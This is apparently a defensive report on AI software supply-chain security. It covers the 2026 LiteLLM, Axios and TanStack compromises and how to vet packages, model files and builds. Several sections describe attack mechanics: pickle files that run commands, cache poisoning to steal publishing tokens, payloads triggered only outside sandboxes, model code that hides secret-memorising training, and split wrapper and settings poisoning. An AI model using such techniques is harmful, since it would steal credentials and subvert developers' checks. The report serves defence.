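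LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline without pinning the version. LiteLLM says every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which held the permanent credentials for publishing the package. The company believes the infected scanner read those credentials. On 24 March the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. The payload looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address the company didn't own.

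The research company FutureSearch reported the malware to PyPI. Callum McMahon confirmed it with help from Claude, using a fresh copy of the package in an isolated container, as Willison (2026) recounts in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. Other users had trouble spreading the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the project owner's account closed the public discussion while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

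Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's report on LiteLLM gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure fits better, because PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would produce only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes. PyPI also calculated that 40–50% of installations had no fixed version and took the newest one.

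Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a wider campaign that also infected npm packages, another security scanner and, on 27 March, the PyPI package telnyx.

### Axios and OpenAI's signing job

Axios is a JavaScript package for sending requests over the web, with more than 100 million downloads a week. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the lead maintainer's account of how an attacker deceived him. The attacker impersonated a company founder, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took to be the missing update, which gave the attacker control of the machine.

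Datadog Security Labs reports that the maintainer's npm account had two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Two-factor authentication offers little protection once an attacker controls a computer where the user has already logged in. Releases in the 1.x series were supposed to use temporary credentials, but the older 0.x series still had a permanent token.

The attacker hid the payload in plain-crypto-js, a dependency added by the malicious Axios release, rather than in Axios itself. The dependency's installation script downloaded a program for controlling the victim's computer and then removed traces of itself. The attacker had published a harmless version of plain-crypto-js about 18 hours earlier, perhaps to make the package look less new. According to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, a scanner run by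 the security company Socket flagged the infected version six minutes after its release and 16 minutes before Axios started to use it. Even so, the malicious Axios 1.14.1 stayed on npm from 00:21 to 03:15 UTC on 31 March. Users reported it within the first hour, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports.

During those three hours, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. The job signed OpenAI's macOS applications, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex, and had access to the certificate that identifies them as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably did not obtain the certificate, partly because of when the payload ran and when the job received the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its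 systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

OpenAI blamed its own configuration. The job used a movable tag instead of the hash of a specific version of the code, and it set no minimum age for new packages.

### TanStack and two employee devices

Six weeks later OpenAI was affected again, this time through TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces TanStack's detailed account of the attack. On 11 May an attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of its repository. To measure how each proposal would affect the software's size, an automated job ran the proposed code without waiting for approval. TanStack had tried to give the job read-only access, but it could still write to a cache of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse. The attacker's code put infected files in this cache. The attacker then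 removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, leaving nothing suspicious visible.

Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the infected files, and the malware read a temporary publishing token from the machine's memory. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, it published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The attacker did not need a maintainer's password or permanent token. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, notes that the releases came from TanStack's genuine publishing identity, so checking who had published them would not have exposed the attack.

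The individual techniques used in the TanStack npm attack were public, though InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) emphasises the attack's sophistication. The attacker had copied verbatim a script for reading the machine's memory, including the comment that credited its source. An outside researcher reported the malware within about half an hour. But npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, so TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the packages itself, and the malicious files remained installable for hours.

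The payload reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers gained access to a limited number of internal code repositories that those employees could use, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI said they took some credentials but no other information or code. The repositories contained signing certificates for its iOS, macOS and Windows products, so OpenAI began replacing the certificates and told Mac users to update their applications by 12 June. It found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised production systems, altered its software or misused the stolen credentials.

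After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun phasing in a minimum age for new packages, but the two devices had not yet received the setting. OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download, which is plausible because the malicious versions were only minutes or hours old when they caused damage.

These are OpenAI's own findings, although it hired an outside forensics firm for both investigations. Other victims have reported similarly limited damage. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a break-in confined to the company's GitHub environment, with no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

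The 2026 payloads were designed to steal credentials. The Axios payload also gave its operators remote control of a machine, so they could have done more. None of these companies reported any tampering with a model, its training code or its data, but a saboteur could still use the same credentials.

### Fix exact versions and control where they come from

A lock file lists the exact version of every package a project uses, including dependencies of dependencies, with a hash for each file. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected by the March attack because it used fixed versions. SANS, an American security training organisation, says lock files also protected organisations from the malicious Axios release.

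The hashes are necessary because the files behind a version number can change. Until 2026, someone with a stolen PyPI credential could add a new file to a years-old release, and an installer given only the version number might then have downloaded that file. Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, announced that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. He knew of no attacker who had exploited the gap. The output of pip freeze, the common command for listing installed Python packages, isn't a proper lock file because it records versions but not hashes.

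Even a hash doesn't show that the file was safe when the developer recorded it. An engineer who had updated a lock file during the Axios attack could have recorded the malicious version and its hash, and every later installation would have matched. TanStack's attacker used a fixed hash to fetch malicious code from an address that named TanStack's own repository. The code existed only in the attacker's copy, but GitHub serves code from all copies of a repository under the original's name. A developer who fixes a dependency to a hash on GitHub should therefore check that the version belongs to one of the project's own branches.

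An internal mirror is a server that stores approved copies of outside packages. If the developer's machines can install only from the mirror, administrators decide where each package comes from, which makes a name clash like torchtriton's easier to prevent. They can also set the release-age rule once on the mirror instead of waiting for every laptop to receive it, which would have helped OpenAI in May. After an attack, they can use the mirror's logs to find which machines downloaded the bad version.

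Running a mirror takes work, and researchers will complain when a package they need isn't on it. A mirror that automatically copies every new release offers little protection, and it may keep serving a malicious file after the public registry has removed it. The developer also has to protect the mirror, since an attacker who controls it can infect every machine that relies on it.

AI developers have another reason to pin package versions. A training run may restart many times over several weeks, and if each restart installs packages again, the code can change mid-run. It is safer to build the container image once, from a lock file, and use it until the run ends.

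### Wait before installing a new release

A release-age delay makes the installer ignore any version published less than a set time ago. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended a seven-day delay in its April 2026 alert on the Axios attack, *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager*. PyPI's guidance uses three days as an example.

Suppose someone discovers a malicious release T days after its publication and everybody immediately stops installing it. A developer that waits D days before installing new releases will never install this one if T is less than D. If T is greater, the developer can still install it during the last T − D days before its discovery. The table applies this to past attacks.

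| Malicious release | Time until withdrawal or discovery | 3-day delay | 7-day delay | 35-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes or 2½ hours | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Axios 1.14.1 | Almost 3 hours | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| TanStack | Hours | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| torchtriton, 2022 | About 5 days | Leaves 2 days of exposure | Blocks it | Blocks it |
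| XZ Utils 5.6.0, 2024 | 34 days | Leaves 31 days | Leaves 27 days | Blocks it by one day |

A seven-day delay is therefore a good defence against noisy credential theft, but a much weaker one against someone as patient as Jia Tan. The 35-day rule would be less effective in practice than it looks in the table. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running a development version of Linux that already included it. If everyone had waited 35 days, probably nobody would have noticed the slow logins by then.

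The same objection applies less strongly to shorter delays. Security companies scan new packages without using them in real work, so they can keep scanning even if all ordinary users wait a week. Socket caught plain-crypto-js this way in six minutes. Attackers will probably respond by writing payloads that are harder to notice. TanStack considered itself lucky that the malware broke its tests, and thought a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer, which would still be well within a week.

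A delay is also awkward for researchers who need the newest software, for example to support a new chip. PyTorch's daily test versions are useful because they are new, but a seven-day rule would make researchers wait a week for each one. Researchers can use these versions without the delay on machines that hold no valuable credentials and can't reach production.

### Make exceptions for urgent fixes

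The main drawback of a delay is that it postpones security fixes. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needs 12 urgent fixes a year. A strict seven-day rule would leave known flaws open for a total of 84 days, while attackers can study each published fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. If the developer can approve exceptions within a day, the total falls to at most 12 days.

Dependabot and Renovate, two common programs for updating dependencies, skip the delay by default for security updates. This is reasonable if they rely on an independent database of known flaws. Trusting the package's own announcement would be dangerous, because an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The Axios attacker used a hijacked maintainer's account to delete warnings. An engineer should confirm the flaw with a source outside the project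 before approving an exception.

The exception should cover one exact version and its hash, and a second person should approve it. The reviewers can compare the new version with the old one, which is often manageable because a security fix tends to be small. A new dependency or installation script should make them suspicious. The malicious Axios release added a dependency that the package had never needed. If the change is too large to read, the developer can first install the new version on an isolated machine without credentials, or turn off the vulnerable feature and wait out the week.

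Developers rarely need an exception to the delay to recover from a malicious release, because they can usually go back to an older version that has already passed it. LiteLLM published a clean version six days after the March attack and, in the meantime, advised users to install version 1.82.6 or earlier.

### Limit what an infected package can do

Some malicious packages will get through, so the developer should also restrict what they can do once installed. The US agency's alert recommends turning off automatic installation scripts in npm. This would have stopped the Axios payload from starting, and OSV suggests it as a temporary defence against the TanStack payload. It would not have stopped the LiteLLM payload, which ran when Python started or when a program loaded the infected file. Some legitimate packages need an installation script to prepare files for the local machine, so the developer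 has to keep a list of packages that are allowed to run one.

Looking for suspicious files after installation is less reliable. TanStack's malicious dependency was designed to fail installation after its script had run. Because the dependency was optional, npm silently discarded it, leaving no trace in the folder of installed packages.

Build jobs should run on separate machines with only the credentials they need. After March, LiteLLM decided to split its tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments so that an infected scanner could no longer reach the publishing credentials. TanStack had also separated its jobs, but they shared a cache. Jobs that handle strangers' code therefore need their own cache as well as their own permissions. OpenAI's certificate probably survived the Axios attack partly because of the order of events. A developer can protect signing keys deliberately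 by keeping them on a machine that installs no outside packages, though that machine would still sign an infected file if it received one.

Restricting outbound traffic makes it harder for a payload to send out stolen data. Blocking known malicious addresses usually comes too late, because they are usually discovered only after an attack. A list of allowed addresses works better on build servers, which normally contact only a few services. It would have blocked both the false address used in the LiteLLM attack and the encrypted messaging network that TanStack's payload used. But torchtriton's payload sent data through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, which firewalls often leave open. TanStack's payload could also spread by publishing infected packages on npm, which many build servers are allowed to contact. On researchers' laptops, a strict list would probably block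 too much legitimate work.

Developers can also reduce risk by using fewer packages. If each of the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's stack had a one-in-100,000 chance of a malicious release each year, an invented figure, the chance of at least one that year would be about 11%. Halving the number of packages would reduce it to about 6%. These estimates assume that attacks are independent, but the spread from Trivy to LiteLLM shows that one compromise can lead to another. Few developers could remove half their packages, because they would have to write replacements, which may contain mistakes. They can start with tools that run near valuable credentials, since an outdated scanner in the release pipeline is more dangerous than a plotting package on a machine that holds no secrets.

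## Handle an unknown program, model file or dataset

Suppose a researcher finds a model on Hugging Face that would save the team a month of work, but the account that published it is three weeks old. The model's folder contains a large weights file, two Python scripts, some settings and a sample of the training data. A release-age delay helps little here because hardly anyone else will use these files and report a problem, so the developer has to check them or refuse them.

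### Why a model file can be a program

Training software has to save models to disk and load them later, and Python's built-in format for this is called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as those that create a list or add numbers to it, but some can import a function installed on the machine and call it with values from the file. An attacker can use these to run operating system commands. The commands run while the model is loading, before anyone uses it, and the file can still produce a working model.

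Safer formats exist, but pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. It found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Many models also come with Python scripts that define their architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. The loading software runs these scripts if the user allows it. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face needed this permission. They also cite *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), which counted more than 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically, across five platforms, none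 of which isolated the code.

Even a plain-text settings file acts as a program if the software that reads it looks up a function named in the file and calls it. Cohen (1987) argued in *Computer Viruses* that there is no fundamental distinction between data and programs. Prompt templates, which put fixed text around each user's question, can also contain conditions that change the text.

Datasets carry similar risks. Some come with a script that prepares the data, and some numerical array files can only be opened with pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites research that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts.

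| What arrives | How it can do harm | Safer choice | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Loading it runs its instructions | A format that stores only numbers | Tampered weights |
| Custom model code | It runs during loading, training and use | The framework's own code for the same architecture | Flaws in the framework |
| Settings file | The loader may call functions it names | Plain values, such as the number of layers | Bad values |
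| Template or formatting script | It changes prompts or answers | One that the developer's staff wrote | Their own mistakes |
| Dataset with a script | The script runs when someone loads the data | Plain text or tables | Poisoned text |

### What safe formats leave open

The safetensors format stores arrays of numbers, along with each array's name, shape and type. It has no instructions for calling functions, so a program can read the weights without running any of the publisher's code. This protects the machine that loads the model, but the model still may not be trustworthy, because the weights themselves can contain a backdoor.

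The developer also needs code for the model's architecture. Digregorio and colleagues point out that weights-only formats shift the problem of trust to this code. Such a format provides very little protection if a researcher then runs the publisher's scripts to use the weights.

Some frameworks try to make complete models safe to load, with mixed results. The same researchers found six previously unknown flaws in Keras's safe mode and the Skops library, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code. In Keras, a settings file could name a function that runs operating system commands in place of a model layer, and Keras would call it. After Keras restricted which outside functions a file could name, the researchers used Keras's own internal functions to turn safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored the safe mode setting without warning when it opened files in an older format.

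Google's security team responded to the last report by saying it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, but the Keras developers still fixed the flaw. Two of the Skops flaws happened because the safety check examined one part of the file's description of a function, while the loader used a different part.

Restricted loaders allow a pickle file to call only approved functions, but they can reject many harmless models. According to Qin and colleagues, a loader called PickleBall failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, including 36 of 51 from a popular family of image models. A researcher whose model won't load is likely to switch the restriction off.

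### Why no detector can be perfect

Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no scanner can recognise every virus without ever raising a false alarm. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them.

No virus detector can accept any program, always finish, and always answer correctly. Suppose one could, and call it D. An attacker could then write a program, C, that runs D on C's own code and does the opposite of what D answers. If D answers "virus", C infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", C infects another program, so D is wrong again.

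The argument also works for actions other than infection. If C deleted a checkpoint instead, the same reasoning would rule out a perfect detector of programs that delete checkpoints. Cohen also extended his result to detectors that watch what a program does.

The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but it allows one whose only mistakes are false alarms. A cautious scanner could refuse every program that it can't show to be harmless. It would refuse C, which would then do nothing, so the result would be a false alarm and not a missed virus. The scanner would also refuse many useful programs.

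Scanners can also detect particular viruses. Cohen's example virus marked infected files with the number 1234567, so a scanner could look for that number. An attacker who knew this could change the mark to 123456. Cohen expected this contest between viruses and scanners to continue, and thought that defenders might have to accept both false alarms and missed viruses.

The proof also depends on C being able to run D. A file that can only hold numbers can't run anything, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen discussed systems restricted in this way, such as one that can only display files, but thought them unsuitable for developing software. The restriction suits model weights better, because the developer needs only the numbers. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) likewise treats the theorem as a reason to redefine the problem and seek solutions that work well in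 practice.

### Check the source, then convert the file

The first step is to find out who published the files and whether they match the original release. An attacker can copy a well-known model, alter it and upload it under a similar name. Comparing the files' hashes with the original publisher's would reveal this, but it wouldn't reveal dishonesty by the original publisher, who could, for example, lie about how the model was trained. Lohn notes that somebody could train a model on a malicious dataset and then supply a clean dataset with it.

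If the publisher offers the weights in safetensors, the developer should use that version instead of the pickle file. Otherwise someone has to convert the pickle file, and the converter usually has to load it first, which may run malicious code. The conversion should therefore be done on an isolated, disposable machine. Malicious code could also tamper with the output, so a second machine should check that the output is a valid safetensors file with the expected arrays.

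### Scan what remains

Static scanners inspect a file without running it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. DITTO traces the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to check whether the suspicious steps look like normal loading.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
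|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could read. This matters most for ModelScan, which failed to read a fifth of the files. Seven files used unusual packaging to hide their pickle instructions, and none of the three older scanners could read them, although the intended framework would have loaded them. A developer should therefore refuse any file that the scanner can't read.

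False alarms are a problem because malicious files are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer scans 10,000 unknown files and 10 of them are malicious. At the measured rates, PickleScan would flag all 10, along with about 2,870 harmless files. DITTO would flag the same 10 and about 70 harmless ones. A person could investigate 80 warnings, but would probably start ignoring them if there were nearly 2,900. Hugging Face uses PickleScan. Qin and colleagues examined 21 recent files that the site had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious.

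DITTO's developers produced its results on a test they assembled themselves. Even a scanner that caught all 92 malicious files could miss up to about 3% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level, and attackers can design new files to get past it. DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on the language model it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

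### Run it in isolation and watch

The developer then runs whatever passes the scan in a disposable environment, preferably a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. The environment should contain no passwords, access tokens or private data, and have no outbound network connection, including DNS. The developer copies the files in, runs the tests and deletes the whole environment afterwards. A payload that starts immediately can do little damage there, and the developer may notice the attempt.

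To recognise an attempt, the developer has to know what normal loading looks like. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) built a tool that records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. They ran about 1,600 ordinary models and checked by hand which requests were legitimate. The list was short, with 4 to 21 entries for each combination of framework and task. The tool treats any other request as suspicious, so it would flag a model that tries to contact a server while loading from a local file.

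The researchers reported no false alarms or missed attacks in tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks. The number of models is impressive, but 31 attacks is a small sample, and other teams have yet to confirm the result. The tool covers loading a model and getting answers from it, but not training it. It also detects only harm to the computer, so it would miss a model that gave wrong answers.

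### Payloads that wait

A payload that waits for a condition, as fast16 did, can pass a sandbox test. Cohen's example virus also had a trigger, such as a date, and an infected program would run almost normally until then.

More testing helps if the trigger occurs by chance. If it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each run, 100 runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and 3,000 runs have about a 95% chance. But attackers can choose a condition that never occurs in a sandbox. For example, a payload could activate only if it finds a cloud password or more than 1,000 accelerators, which a safe test environment doesn't have.

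The developer can trigger some of these payloads by setting the clock forward, planting fake passwords and imitating a larger cluster. Nobody can test every condition an attacker might think of, so the restrictions should stay in place after the tests. A model that passes the tests on a machine without network access should also do its real work without network access, if the job allows it.

### Code that steals secrets through the model

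Isolation also has a limit, because the finished model has to be available to users. Li and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this. The attacker publishes a model whose custom code looks like an ordinary architecture. A company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on private data, using machines with no outside connection, and then offers it to customers. The attacker can only ask the model questions, as any customer could.

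During fine-tuning, the hidden code looks for text that resembles passwords, keys or personal identifiers. It creates extra training examples that link each secret to a question the attacker can work out later, and repeats them until the model has memorised the answers. The reported loss excludes these examples, so the loss curve looks close to normal. Each answer includes a check code so the attacker can tell real secrets from ones the model has made up.

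The researchers planted artificial secrets in three datasets, where they made up about 0.37% of the text, similar to the proportion the researchers had measured in a collection of real emails. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the attack recovered exact copies of 98.4% to 100% of the secrets. The model performed 1.0–2.9% worse on its intended tasks than after clean fine-tuning. But the attack had limited capacity, and its success rate fell to 67% when the researchers increased the share of secrets to 0.68%.

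Four static analysis tools, including ModelScan, raised no alerts about the code. Language models reviewed it 30 times and never identified the attack. They usually described the code as unconventional engineering. System call monitoring would probably miss it too, because the code only does arithmetic on data that the model is supposed to read. An output filter stopped 77% of the stolen secrets when they were in plain form, but only 6% after the researchers disguised them.

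Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single example, reduced the attack's success rate to zero. But it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues note that malicious model code could disable it. They recommend refusing custom code by default and removing credentials from the data first, which both have smaller drawbacks. The attack also made training 13.8% slower, which a team might notice if it had timed the same job with trusted code.

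An earlier attack that used only poisoned weights recovered none of the secrets in the same tests. This is some evidence that loading safetensors weights with the framework's own code would remove much of the danger, although other attacks through weights may work better. Li and colleagues studied theft, but code with this much control over training could plant a backdoor instead, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's poisoned loss code did.

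### Harmless-looking files that act together

Checking files one at a time can miss an attack that is split between them. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built such an attack from a settings file and a wrapper (the script that prepares prompts and formats answers), without changing the model's weights.

The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the settings contained two hashes. When the application ran, the wrapper calculated one hash from the marker and a secret key, and another from its own text. It changed the model's answer only if both matched the hashes in the settings. The key was in neither file, so a test run without the key would show normal answers. Someone reading the settings would see only two meaningless strings.

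The researchers tried this with 15 models in 75 configurations. The condition always worked as intended, which isn't surprising because it is ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model. The payload was a harmless change, such as a banner added to the answer. On the five main models, it succeeded in 91–100% of cases without defences and 68–82% when any one of four defences was applied. One of those defences, signing the weights but not the wrapper or settings, left the success rate at 75–82%.

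Signing the complete set of files blocks the attack, according to Arif and colleagues. This works when somebody has altered a trustworthy publisher's release, but a malicious publisher could also sign the complete set.

The attack is probably harder to carry out than the success rates suggest. The wrapper has to contain the code that changes the answer, and a careful reader might find it. Somebody also has to put the secret key into the victim's environment. That would be hard for an outsider but easy for a contractor who manages the deployment.

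### Admit or refuse

The developer should refuse files that the scanner can't read, that make unexplained requests when run in isolation, or that need custom code nobody has time to read. If the files pass, the approval record should list the hash of every file in the folder, including settings and templates. If any file changes, the developer should check the whole set again, because a new settings file could activate code that was previously harmless.

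How strict the checks should be depends on how the files will be used. A researcher who only wants to compare a model's scores can run it in a disposable machine and delete the machine afterward. A model that will write training data for the developer's next system needs much more scrutiny, because its faults could spread to that system. In the example at the start, the team could take the weights in safetensors format and leave out both scripts. If the model won't work without the scripts, an engineer will have to read them, which will take up part of the month the model was supposed to save.

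## Verify that what runs was built from reviewed source

Engineers review source code, but the machines run container images that a build pipeline assembled from that source and weights that a training run produced. An attacker can tamper with those files without changing the reviewed source, so the developer needs evidence connecting each file that runs to source that somebody approved. This evidence can be strong for ordinary software but is much weaker for trained weights, because a large training run is too expensive to repeat and repeating it probably wouldn't produce the same file.

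### From a commit to a running service

Suppose an engineer fixes a bug in the program that serves the developer's model to users. The fix enters the repository as a commit, a recorded change with its own hash. The engineer signs the commit with a private key, and a second person approves it. The build server checks the signature itself, so somebody who breaks into the repository can't add a change in an employee's name without that employee's key.

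The build server then turns that exact commit into a container image. It should start each build with nothing left over from other jobs. When the build ends, the build service signs a provenance attestation, a statement of which source and build process produced a file. The attestation includes the image's hash, so if the image changes later, its hash will no longer match.

Many projects sign files with Sigstore. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore computes a file's hash, signs the hash, ties the signature to an online identity and records both in a transparency log. The owner of that identity can search the log for signatures they didn't make.

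Finally, the production machines check the image before starting it. They should refuse it if its attestation is missing, doesn't match the image's hash, or names the wrong repository or builder. Each check closes a different gap, and SLSA, an industry standard described below, lists real attacks for most of these gaps.

| Where the tampering happens | Recorded case | Check | What still gets through |
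|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository | PHP: an attacker added two malicious commits on the project's own server | Signed and approved commits | A malicious change that the reviewer misses |
| Build | SolarWinds: an implant added malicious code during each build | Isolated builder | Malicious source or dependencies |
| Finished file | Codecov: an attacker uploaded a malicious file with leaked credentials | Provenance attestation | Anything that went wrong before the builder signed |
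| Running service | None listed | Verification at deployment | Files that the service downloads after the check |

It is easy to forget to check the name of the repository a package was built from. In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the company's own pipeline built the malicious version from a lookalike repository. An accurate attestation would have listed the lookalike as the source, and a rule that accepted only builds from the real repository would have rejected the package.

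### The SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") grades how difficult it is to forge an attestation or interfere with the build it describes. The levels in the table come from SLSA's Build track, which covers build services.

| Level | Requirement | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Users don't know how anyone built the file |
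| 1 | The build automatically produces a record of its source and process | Mistakes, such as building the wrong version | Anyone can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | Tampering after the build | Code inside the build may interfere with it |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from them | Most tampering during the build | Malicious source, and flaws in the service itself |

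Level 2 may be enough to deter an employee who fears dismissal, because getting around it requires a deliberate attack. Level 3 should stop most insiders and attackers using stolen accounts from altering a build, but reaching it usually requires major changes to the build service.

A valid attestation at either level records which service ran the build, which instructions and source version it used, and the hash of the file it produced. It doesn't show that the source is harmless or that anyone reviewed it. Version 1.2 of the standard added separate levels for source code, which record whether the review rules were in force and who took part. The levels also don't cover dependencies, so a Level 3 container image can include thousands of packages of unknown origin.

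### TanStack's attestations were accurate

The malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 carried valid attestations that correctly listed TanStack's repository, its normal release job and GitHub's build service. But the release job had also loaded infected files that an outsider's code had placed in a shared cache. The attestations didn't record this, so a user who checked every field would still have accepted the malware.

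Several reports said the attestations met SLSA Level 3, but SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), named after the malware, says npm's built-in system reaches only Level 2. The TanStack attack used one build to put false entries in another's cache, read the service's signing secrets, and influence the environment of a later build, all of which Level 3 forbids.

The SLSA project has an interest in defending its standard, but these rules do seem to block the route the attacker took. They wouldn't have corrected the original mistake of automatically running a stranger's code with too much access, and that code might have found something else to steal. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by using shared build instructions that individual engineers can't edit, so they have to trust whoever controls those instructions.

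GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a narrower fix in June. If someone without write access to a repository can trigger a job, that job can no longer write to the cache that the repository's main jobs use. This stops an outsider's proposed change from reaching the release job through the cache, but malware that gets into the release job another way could still steal its publishing token.

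The attack did leave one visible sign, which was that both jobs that published malicious packages failed because the malware broke TanStack's tests. SLSA notes that standard tools for checking attestations ignore whether the job succeeded, and suggests an alert whenever a failed job publishes something. The alert takes little effort to set up and is worth having, but it only catches malware that makes the job fail.

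Few developers could check every attestation for thousands of packages themselves. SLSA lets a trusted verifier check them once and sign a summary for everyone else. The verifier then becomes part of the developer's trusted base, the small set of components that must be sound for every other check to be reliable. The trusted base also includes the build service and the program that checks images at deployment. These components deserve closer review than ordinary code.

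### Rebuild the software and compare hashes

A developer can avoid relying on one build service by having a second, independent service build the same source. If the resulting files have the same hash, an attacker could have altered them only by tampering with both builds in the same way. Engineers call a build reproducible if it passes this test.

Ordinary builds of the same source often differ at first for harmless reasons. They can include the build time, the folder name, or files in the order the disk listed them. Engineers remove these differences or record them so that others can reproduce them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, report that over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, come out identical in continuous tests.

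An independent rebuild would probably have exposed the TanStack malware, because a clean machine wouldn't have had the infected cache. But those packages did their damage within hours, so rebuilders have to compare their build with the published package before anyone installs a new version. Delaying installation until a release reaches a minimum age gives them time to do this.

Builds with matching hashes can still be malicious. If a reviewer approves a malicious line, both builders will include it, and a compromised compiler that both use could also produce matching malicious files. The second builder should therefore have different administrators and get its tools separately. Building a container image twice takes very little compute compared with the training run that will depend on it, so container images are a good place for a developer to start.

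### Why training rarely repeats exactly

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of an addition can change the result. With 1e20 meaning 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(1e20 − 1e20) + 1 = 1

1e20 + (−1e20 + 1) = 0

In the first line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 1. In the second, the computer has to store −1e20 + 1, which needs 20 digits. The usual format keeps about 16, so the result rounds to −1e20 and the 1 is lost. Training often uses formats that keep only two or three digits, so the same loss happens with much smaller numbers.

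At each training step, the accelerators add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. This variation changes the weights only slightly at first, but the differences accumulate from step to step.

Engineers can make the software add numbers in a fixed order, as Argonne's 50 identical steps suggest, but this usually slows training. A different chip, library version or number of machines may still change the result.

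Liu and Tsai studied the same problem in a much smaller job, quantization, which compresses a finished model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Repeating the job ten times on one machine with the same program produced identical files. But two types of processor produced different files for three of the four compression formats, because a setting let one processor multiply and add in a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Turning the setting off made the files match in all four formats and changed a standard measure of the model's error by only 0.06%. A training run has many more sources of variation, so changing one setting is unlikely to be enough to make its results match.

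### Check a training run by replaying parts of it

A verifier can still repeat short stretches of a run and see whether the results are close. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes that the person training the model divide the run into segments of a fixed number of steps and save a checkpoint at each boundary. A program hashes the checkpoints, combines the hashes in pairs until one hash represents them all (a Merkle tree), and publishes this final hash in a permanent record. A random draw decides which segments to check only after the hash is published, so a saboteur can't know in advance which ones to leave alone.

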